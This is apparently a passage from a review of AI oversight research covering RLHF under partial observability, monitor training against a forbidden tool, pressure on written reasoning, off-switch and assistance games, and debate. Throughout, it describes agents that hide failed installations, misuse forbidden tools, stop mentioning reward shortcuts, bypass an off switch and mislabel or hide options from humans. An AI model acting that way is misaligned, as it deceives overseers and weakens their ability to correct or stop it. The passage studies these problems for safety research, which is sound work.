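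Making the judge more suspicious does not always help. If the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. But a judge with 90% suspicion scores the log from stopping at $1 - 0.9 \times 6 = -4.4$. Openly trying CUDA has an average return of −2.5, which is worse than stopping, but the judge scores it higher. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail to show that it is not hiding one, a behavior called overjustification. A trusting judge would instead teach it to attempt the installation and hide any failure. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes the judge score the best policy highest.

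The judge is mistaken about the agent's policy as well as about a single log. If an agent always tries CUDA and always suppresses errors, a drivers-only log always means a hidden failure. A judge who knew this would score that log at −5, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that a judge who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would value every policy correctly on average, even without seeing anything. They call this case unrealistic, since a judge rarely knows the policy, and training keeps changing it.

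### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

An obvious remedy is to tell the training program what the judge could not see and what they probably assumed. A second example shows how this can work. An agent installs Python, which earns 1 point, and can then try installing NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The installation works half the time. Success earns 5 more points, and failure loses 1. Errors always appear in the log, but a success normally leaves no message. The agent can turn on a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but this subtracts 1 point because the judge dislikes reading it.

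| What the agent does after installing Python | True average return | Looks to a judge 90% sure that silence means success | Looks to a judge 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries NumPy with the normal log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Tries NumPy with the detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to stop and take credit for NumPy if the judge is trusting, and to produce the unwanted log if the judge is sceptical. A program that is given the trusting judge's 90% belief can correct the mistake.

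1. It learns from other logs that an attempt at NumPy without Python fails and scores −1, against 0 for doing nothing. A failure therefore costs 1.
2. Installing Python and then failing at NumPy scores 0, so Python alone must be worth 1.
3. The judge scores a log that mentions only Python at 5.5, which is 90% of the value of a silent success plus 10% of the value of stopping. A silent success is therefore worth $(5.5 - 0.1 \times 1)/0.9 = 6$.

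The program now has the correct reward and can train the agent to use the normal log.

The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's scores reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases. If the judge thinks the cases equally likely, a reward of 11 for each would lead to the same comparisons as 1 for success with errors shown and 21 for success with errors suppressed. A program with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs could still choose 1 and 21, which would teach the agent to suppress errors.

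In general, the program cannot rule out any change to the returns that leaves the judge's expected return the same for every log. These are the changes $G'$ that some assignment of rewards to states can produce and that satisfy $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, where $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. When it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

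They tested the correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, the agent still hid its errors.

### When the judge sees it but misses it

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is simple or has a security flaw, because people reading a log don't form probabilities over every state the computer might have been in. The judge's score is the sum of the features they think are present, each weighted by how much they value it.

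This version also covers a judge who sees everything but misunderstands it. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 2 points and a security flaw at −5. They read a working program, miss its flaw and score it at 2. If they never notice a flaw, their scores don't show how they value flaws, and a training program could just as well infer that the reviewer likes flaws.

The problem is solved if the reviewer also scores a second working program and notices its flaw. The reviewer scores this program at −3, so a flaw must be worth −5. The training program can then correct the score of the program the reviewer misjudged, if it has the information that this program contains a flaw the reviewer missed.

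The general condition is that the features the judge believes they saw, across all the examples, can be combined to give the true features of anything the agent might do. If $\lambda(s)$ lists the true features of an attempt and $\epsilon(o)$ lists those the judge perceives in example $o$, it is enough that

$$\lambda(s) = \sum_o Z_{s,o}\, \epsilon(o)$$

for some set of weights $Z$. The judge can be wrong about individual examples, as long as their beliefs vary enough between examples and the program knows what those beliefs are.

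Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people care about. They prove that a richer list would also work if it could reproduce the judge's true values and scores and left no ambiguity of its own. They suggest taking such features from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

### Evidence from trained models

The problem predates language models. Lang and Forré cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour.

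*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied question answering and programming with evaluators who had limited time or expertise. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade these evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, training did not reward better explanations, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators said they were unsure. Correct work can therefore look worse than it is, which Lang and colleagues call underestimation.

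In more recent experiments, agents can take actions the judge does not see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave small language models a search task and a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. The table shows how often the models used the forbidden tool.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
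|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for final answers only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| With a fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 100% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| With a fixed monitor that must cite evidence | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| With the evidence-citing monitor, trained alongside the agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of this was rule-breaking that the reward could not detect, and much less was lying. After training for final answers, the models presented the tool's output as an ordinary search result in 5% to 15% of cases. In Li and colleagues' role-playing task about admitting mistakes and hidden motives, the deception rate after such training rose from 88% to 93% for Gemma and fell from 69% to 31% for the larger Qwen model. These results do not support their claim that the training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks.

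The evidence-citing monitor reads the whole record of the agent's actions, names a suspicious one and quotes evidence for it. A separate program checks that the quotes appear in the record, and a language model then decides whether they support the accusation. The agent loses more for a confirmed violation than it could gain from a correct answer. When the researchers removed the check on quotes, the language model accepted about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

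Training the monitor also made the agents better at the task without the forbidden tool. The larger Qwen model reached correct answers by permitted means 47% of the time, up from 33% before any training. A rival method trained agents to look for deception in their own reasoning. It also stopped them using the tool, but it left all three models worse at the task than before any training.

### Training on written reasoning

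Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a judge more to look at. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how this can backfire. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any product. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

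Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less.

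At the end, the reasoning still revealed almost two-thirds of the shortcuts. But a judge who counted only mentions would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

Lang and colleagues exclude this kind of problem from their analysis by assuming that what the judge sees depends on the state of the world, not directly on what the agent chooses to report. But a model that writes its own reasoning can remove evidence by leaving out words. In Li and colleagues' search task, a call to the forbidden tool stays in the record whatever the agent writes. That may be why their penalty stopped the behaviour, while pressure on written reasoning in Google's run mainly made the model mention its shortcuts less.

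### Missing information or limited skill?

The proof about deceptive inflation and overjustification uses only the gap between how good an attempt looks and how good it is, whatever the cause of that gap. A novice who rated chess games by how strong each position looked could also teach a program to produce positions that look strong but lose, even though nothing on the board is hidden. Chess programs avoid this because the rules of the game determine the reward.

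Showing the judge everything would fix the CUDA example, because a complete log would include the error, but it would not help the reviewer who reads a program and misses its security flaw. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also seem to have lacked time and skill more than access to information, since automatic tests could identify programs that people wrongly approved.

Li and colleagues' experiment separates the two causes better. Agents rewarded only for final answers broke the rule because the reward did not depend on anything else they did, so the problem began with missing information. But agents trained against the fixed monitor that had to cite evidence still used the forbidden tool in 25% to 97% of cases, even though that monitor could read the whole record. Training the monitor alongside the agent eliminated the behaviour. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter monitor did just as well when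 overseeing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the monitor did not have to be as capable as the agent. However, a call to a forbidden tool is easy to recognise once a monitor knows to look for it, and a small monitor with a complete record might still miss a subtle flaw in a long program.

Judges can also mispredict how an AI's advice will affect them later, which *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes from Lang and colleagues' problem. A customer might give a shopping assistant a high rating, then find a week later that the product it recommended does not do what they need. A complete record of the conversation would not have helped, because the evidence did not exist yet. *RLHS* proposes simulating what happens next and collecting the feedback in hindsight.

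## Assistance and shutdown when human and AI know different things

The agent that hid its failed installation gained from looking better than it was. An assistance game removes this conflict of interest because the human and the AI share one payoff, though the AI does not know everything the human wants. Any problems that remain in such a game must have a cause other than conflicting interests.

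Sharing a payoff is enough to fix a simple version of the installation problem. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant on a machine that keeps no log. It tries to install CUDA, which works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it earns them both 1 point if the installation worked and loses them both 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would lose them half a point on average, so the human would not run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success. They then earn half a point on average, so the best assistant turns logging on and reveals its errors.

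### The off-switch game

An AI might not let a person stop it. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

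A rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of the better option between acting and switching off. Waiting is never worse than either, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once earns $8 - 4 = 4$ on average, while waiting earns 8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

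The off-switch game has hidden information because the robot cannot observe what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) uses Harsanyi's method to represent this as a chance event that sets $U$ at the start. The robot's reason to defer in this game is that it lacks this information, so hidden information alone does not stop an AI from deferring.

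Human mistakes weaken that reason. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting in the example is worth $8 - 12e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below one third. If the robot were 99% sure the action was worth 10, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting $9.9 - 10.1e$, so an error rate of 2% would be enough to make it act alone. Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

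They also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and waiting could not help.

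A robot that is too unsure about what people want is of little use to them, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

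Later work has modelled the human more realistically. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a robot learn preferences from the choices of a human who sometimes cannot tell similar options apart. The robot still had to be uncertain about those preferences to leave its off switch alone.

### The file-deletion game

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the human and the assistant each see part of the situation, then play as before with a shared payoff.

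In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The assistant has either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
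|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff overall is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

These decisions are right for modern code but exactly wrong for legacy code, since the human blocks it where it works and allows it where it fails. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. The average payoff rises to

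$$\frac{3 - 1 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

This is the best they can do, so an assistant that shares the human's goals and serves a perfectly rational human still bypasses the off switch half the time.

Hidden information causes this. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could approve only the two combinations that work. Their average payoff would be $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$, and the assistant could always wait.

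### Who should decide

The file-deletion game causes trouble because each side knows something useful that the other does not. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the human has already seen. Some optimal pair of policies then has the assistant always wait. If the human's observations are redundant instead, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. In both cases, the better-informed side can decide alone, even if neither side knows everything.

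The original off-switch game is a special case in which the human knows $U$ and the robot knows nothing the human doesn't. An AI that has read a whole codebase for a manager who has read none of it may be close to the opposite, except that the manager still knows what the software is for.

### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues found that an assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more. In their example, the human's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

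| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits. The human refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the full number, the best human policy is to refuse only on 1.0. This avoids the crash, which has a payoff of −5, but with type A code it blocks a gain of 1 and allows a loss of 2. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. If the assistant still waited every time, the average would be 7/6, so the human's extra knowledge helps either way but helps more when the assistant defers less.

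An assistant can also defer less when it knows less. Suppose it offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but its fixes sometimes introduce new ones. The programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and the assistant can see how many bugs there are.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can count the bugs acts alone only when there are many, because a fix then helps everyone. Otherwise it waits, and the expert refuses the fix. If the assistant cannot tell "some" bugs from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because a fix is still worth 0.5 to an expert on average across the two. This lowers the average payoff from 11/6 to 5/3.

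Giving the assistant more messages to choose from can also make it wait either more or less often. In one family of games, an assistant that cannot send messages does best by always waiting. With two possible messages, it does best by waiting only in certain cases, and Garber and colleagues can make those cases as rare as they like. With three, it can describe everything it sees, and always waiting is optimal again.

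In all these games, extra information and messages never reduce the payoff of the best pair of policies. They change which outcomes the pair can reach, and the best outcome may require the AI to defer more or less. Giving an overseer a little more information therefore doesn't reliably make an AI easy to stop, though telling the overseer everything the AI knows would be enough.

### Hiding information to help

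An assistant with the same goals as the human may also limit what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action "observation-interfering" if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if a person who doesn't know the true situation could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise.

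In their example, a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the human's other software. It cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose the list has five versions, two of which are compatible. A human choosing at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the human always succeeds.

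Removing entries counts as interference, because anyone with the full list could have produced the shorter one. But a human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, since every version on it works. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and filtering does not interfere under this definition. They prove that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids this second kind of interference. In practice, a user may not know the policy and might conclude that the missing versions do not exist.

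Filtering the list conveys what the assistant knows, but an assistant might also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, and will later leave a similar choice to the assistant. The assistant needs to know whether the human prefers computers built for graphics processing, so it falsely labels one of the two as a graphics computer and watches which one the human picks. This can work even if the human knows that the assistant sometimes mislabels computers, as long as the label is true often enough to affect the choice.

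Another reason is to protect the human from their own mistakes. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. The model human follows the same choice formula as the RLHF judge, with $\beta = 1$ and expected values in place of returns, and so makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The summary leaves a choice between 4 and 0, which earns

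$$\frac{4}{1 + e^{-4}} \approx 3.93.$$

With the manual, the human faces a difference of 1 half the time and 7 the other half, and earns

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{7}{1 + e^{-7}} \approx 3.86.$$

The assistant therefore hides the manual. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but this calculation doesn't include length. The summary does better only because it keeps the human from learning that the choice is sometimes unimportant, so the example depends heavily on this model of human error.

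Different changes remove each reason for interfering.

| Why the assistant interferes | Does better communication remove the need? | Does an optimal human remove the need? |
|---|---|---|
| To convey what it knows | Yes, if it can tell the human | No |
| To learn what the human wants | Yes, if the human can tell it | Yes, but the human may have to use choices as a code |
| To prevent human mistakes | No | Yes |

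Preventing mistakes is the only one of these reasons that does not depend on private information. Communication can help with the other two only if it is clear and takes little effort, and a person may not have time to read everything an assistant could report.

Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off with a choice among five products, each with a value equal to the sum of two numbers. The human saw the first number for every product. The assistant saw the second number for some products and could hide products from the human. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff, but the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding them. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left the human no choice. No people took part, so the simulation does not show how real users would respond to missing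 options.

### How strong are the assumptions?

Garber and colleagues assume exactly shared payoffs, a rational human, a single decision and free human feedback. Real assistants rarely meet all four conditions. But most of these assumptions make deference easier, so it is more worrying that deference fails under them than if it failed under less favorable ones. The results also hold when the human is limited in one way. In the file-deletion game, a human who infers nothing from being asked would make the same decisions, and the assistant would still run legacy code without asking.

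A better objection is that the examples may be unusual. Garber and colleagues built them to prove that the effects are possible and leave open how often such situations arise. They also show that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard in general, so a real AI may not follow the optimal policy.

The assumption that feedback is free matters even in the original game. Waiting was worth 4 points more than acting in the first example, so a robot that shared the human's payoff would stop asking if each question took up more than 4 points' worth of the human's time and attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated version in which asking can lower the payoff and both sides see the full state. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The paper proves that if the two sides' incentives fit together in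 a particular way, the AI cannot benefit from acting more independently at the human's expense.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combines costly questions with private information on both sides. In the main example, a warehouse robot can retrieve an item at high speed. This is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is damaged. The robot can see the damage, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of it. To the operator, the retrieval is worth

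$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49,$$

so an operator who treats a request for permission as routine will approve it. A request costs 100, and the robot expects it to change nothing, so it does not ask and brings down the stack.

The operator and the robot can avoid the accident if both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen damage. The operator then stops the retrieval, and they lose only the 100. The robot is also unsure of the operator's priorities, and some operators would want the item anyway. Asking is still worthwhile if the chance that the operator would object is above $100/840$, or about 12%.

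Tong also shows that repetition can help. An operator who sees enough bad outcomes will start to intervene when asked. If the operator instead learns that requests mean danger, a single request can be enough, though in Tong's model the operator changes one round too late to stop the first retrieval.

### Is less deference a problem?

Garber and colleagues argue that running legacy code without permission may still be a safety problem even though it raises the human's average payoff from 1 to 7/4. The best pair of policies is by definition the one that gives the human the highest average payoff, but the payoff function may leave out things the human cares about. For instance, a person might value being asked even when asking leads to a worse decision.

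The stronger reply is that an overseer usually cannot confirm that the AI shares their goals. In the file-deletion game, the human cannot see the code, so at that moment they cannot tell an assistant that bypasses the switch because the code is legacy from one that bypasses it to avoid being stopped. Suppose the human could require the assistant always to wait, and believes that an assistant with different goals would do 100 points of damage on average if free to act alone. If the goals are shared, letting the assistant act alone gains 0.75 points. The human should then allow it only if they are more than 99.3% sure that the goals are shared.

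*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving the AI a reward with five parts, each taking precedence over those after it: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. If the weights on these parts are far enough apart, the AI waits whenever it can, regardless of what it and the human each know. The counterintuitive effects that Garber and colleagues found therefore disappear. The proof assumes that the AI has these priorities, which training would have to produce.

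Nayebi also proves that deference and benefit are logically independent, so an AI can always wait for permission and still do harm. If the robot in Tong's warehouse asked about every retrieval, its requests would not help the operator identify the dangerous one, and the operator would approve it. To prevent this, the robot would also have to say what it saw. Nayebi's truthfulness term penalises false statements but not silence, so the incentive to mention the bracket would have to come from the task reward, which may be wrong if the AI does not share the human's goals.

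## Debate as a way to oversee a better-informed AI

The warehouse operator who cannot see a damaged bracket depends on the robot to mention it. A second AI that also saw the bracket, and gained by pointing out what the robot left out, would give the operator another way to learn about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training pairs of AI systems to oppose each other in this way.

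### The debate game

Debate has simple rules.

1. Two debaters see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss.

Both debaters see every statement before they reply, so this is a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, like chess. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would work as well here as it had in Go. They point out that a novice cannot judge a move that AlphaZero recommends. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, the first can answer the reply, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score. (If both copies share a blind spot, as KataGo's did for rings of stones, neither will find the reply that refutes a bad move.)

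The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose Ann claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The judge has time to test one number but not 20. Ann has to split her total, so she says there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Since the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, and Bob challenges the first part. Ann splits it into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the second part. After a few more splits, Ann has to claim that a particular number, such as 9, is prime, and the judge tests it. For numbers up to a million, about 20 splits are enough. If Ann's first total had been right, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

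### How much a weak judge can settle

To estimate how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Ann can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

She can open with a statement $x_0$ and then, whatever Bob replies, keep responding so that the judge finally decides in her favor.

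If there are no statements, the judge can settle only the problems that $H$ can solve alone, a class called P. If Ann makes one statement, she can present a solution for the judge to check, like a completed sudoku, so the judge can settle problems in the class NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the winner of a Go position on a board of any size, with a limit on the number of turns.

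The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. Debate under these rules cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by searching through the possible exchanges one at a time, which takes only polynomial memory. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge designed to suit the problem, so it does not show that a person reading an argument in English will pick the truthful side.

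The judge does not have to read the whole debate. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes a proof that a judge who makes a few random choices can pick the winner after reading a fixed number of bits, however long the debate was. The debaters have to encode their statements in a special way, and the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a related result in which the number of queries the judge makes grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

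### What both debaters need to see

The argument for debate assumes that both debaters can see:

- the question and all the material that bears on it
- every statement made so far
- how the judge will decide.

The judge can decide with much less information. If the question concerns an image of ten billion pixels, the debaters can show the judge the few pixels they disagree about. But what they show must be genuine, like the sellers' unforgeable certificates in the earlier case. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

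Debate therefore works better when both debaters know more than the judge than when one debater knows more than the other. Suppose Ann is a coding agent and only she knows that a test failed. Bob cannot challenge her report unless he can read the same logs, however much he would gain by challenging it.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies debates in which only one debater holds the evidence for a claim and wants to convince the judge without revealing it. In its abstract model, a single debater could offer the same guarantees without an opponent if that opponent has limited computing power and no access to the evidence, roughly because the judge could run such an opponent as a program. The paper's impossibility result about keeping such evidence secret therefore applies to these debates too.

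Debaters also cannot normally see each other's internal computations. To bring debate closer to perfect information, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the activations (the numbers computed inside a neural network) from the other's earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

### A judge who sees six pixels

In their own experiment, Irving and colleagues showed both debaters an image of a handwritten digit but hid almost all of it from the judge. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single bright pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. The table compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with how often the honest debater won.

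| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar need not name a digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance makes a large difference. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and can change plans to suit the pixels already revealed.

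The remaining errors depended on what the debaters could prove. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. An honest debater could have refuted the claim that a 5 was an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules allowed debaters to show only bright pixels.

The researchers also tried an informal version with people, who argued in ordinary language about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel in the whole debate. The researchers found that lying was extremely difficult, because the threat of revealing a pixel was often enough to prevent it. If Ann lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't reveal it, he effectively admits that she is right.

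### Questioning a debater who cannot see what came later

Debates between people about harder questions went less well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, used physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, even capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, changed the subject and used ambiguous words.

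The prime-counting debate shows how ambiguity helps a liar. Suppose Ann says that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which makes five. If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she can add the two counts, but the second should be one. Ann can wait to see which part Bob challenges and then choose the meaning that makes that part true. Liars in the physics debates could exploit the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" in the same way.

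Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent attacked, so it cannot adapt its answer. If it says that "between" excludes 5, Bob attacks the count, and if it says that "between" includes 5, he attacks the sum.

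Ann could answer at random, but Bob can ask about ten copies of her the same question and choose which answers to show the judge. If each copy picks one of two meanings by tossing a coin, the chance that Bob gets both answers is $1 - 2/2^{10}$, or 99.8%. He can then show that Ann contradicts herself.

Hiding the earlier answers gives the judge more power, much as police learn more by questioning suspects in separate rooms. Suppose Ann falsely claims that she can colour three regions, each touching the other two, with only red and blue so that no neighbours match. The judge may ask about two regions. If Ann hears both questions, she says "red" and then "blue" and never gets caught. Suppose instead that two identical copies of her answer separately, and neither knows what the other was asked. If her answers are fixed, at least two of the three regions must share a colour, so a judge who picks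 a pair at random catches her at least a third of the time. If Bob can predict her answers, he can pick a pair that exposes her. The same method works even when the full answer is far too long to write down.

Cross-examination may cause problems in training. Debaters have an incentive to be unpredictable to their opponents while agreeing with their own copies, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium. People cannot be copied, so the researchers proposed rules that approximate questioning a copy. In one version, a partner who has left the room answers a question about an earlier statement after seeing only the part of the debate that preceded it.

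### What hidden moves add in theory

A judge can create a similar advantage by talking to each debater in private. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved the main result in 1997, as *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) reports. The judge runs in polynomial time, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the one who is right answers honestly. With a polynomial number of rounds of private messages, the judge can settle exactly the problems in EXP, which are those a computer can solve in exponential time. With only one round, the judge can still settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

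The judge's random choices must also stay hidden from the debaters. If they can see them, the class is only PSPACE, even with many rounds, according to *Class Description*, a reference page on such games.

Forgetting can further expand the class of problems that debate can decide. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied debaters who cannot remember everything they have said and heard. If only the debater who says "yes" has this limitation, the class is NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The saved copies used in cross-examination are similarly limited, and Barnes and colleagues also give NEXP as the class for their method.

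Results on the complexity of games follow the same pattern. Reif (1984) proved in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* that finding the winner of the hardest games with private positions takes doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$. Shen and Wu (2014) explain in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* that comparable games without hidden information take exponential time. These games have no limit on the number of moves, so Reif's theorem does not apply directly to debates.

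| What the players know | Polynomially many moves | No limit on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | Exponential time |
| Only part of what the opponent does, but all of their own past | EXP | Doubly exponential time |
| The player who says "yes" also forgets part of their own past | NEXP | – |

Computer scientists expect PSPACE, EXP and NEXP to be different classes, but nobody has proved that each is larger than the one before.

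In these results, hidden information makes the game harder to play, which also allows it to settle harder questions. The judge benefits only if the debaters can play this harder game well, and real debaters may not have enough computing power to do so.

### Obfuscated arguments

Limited computing power causes a more serious problem even when nothing is hidden. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

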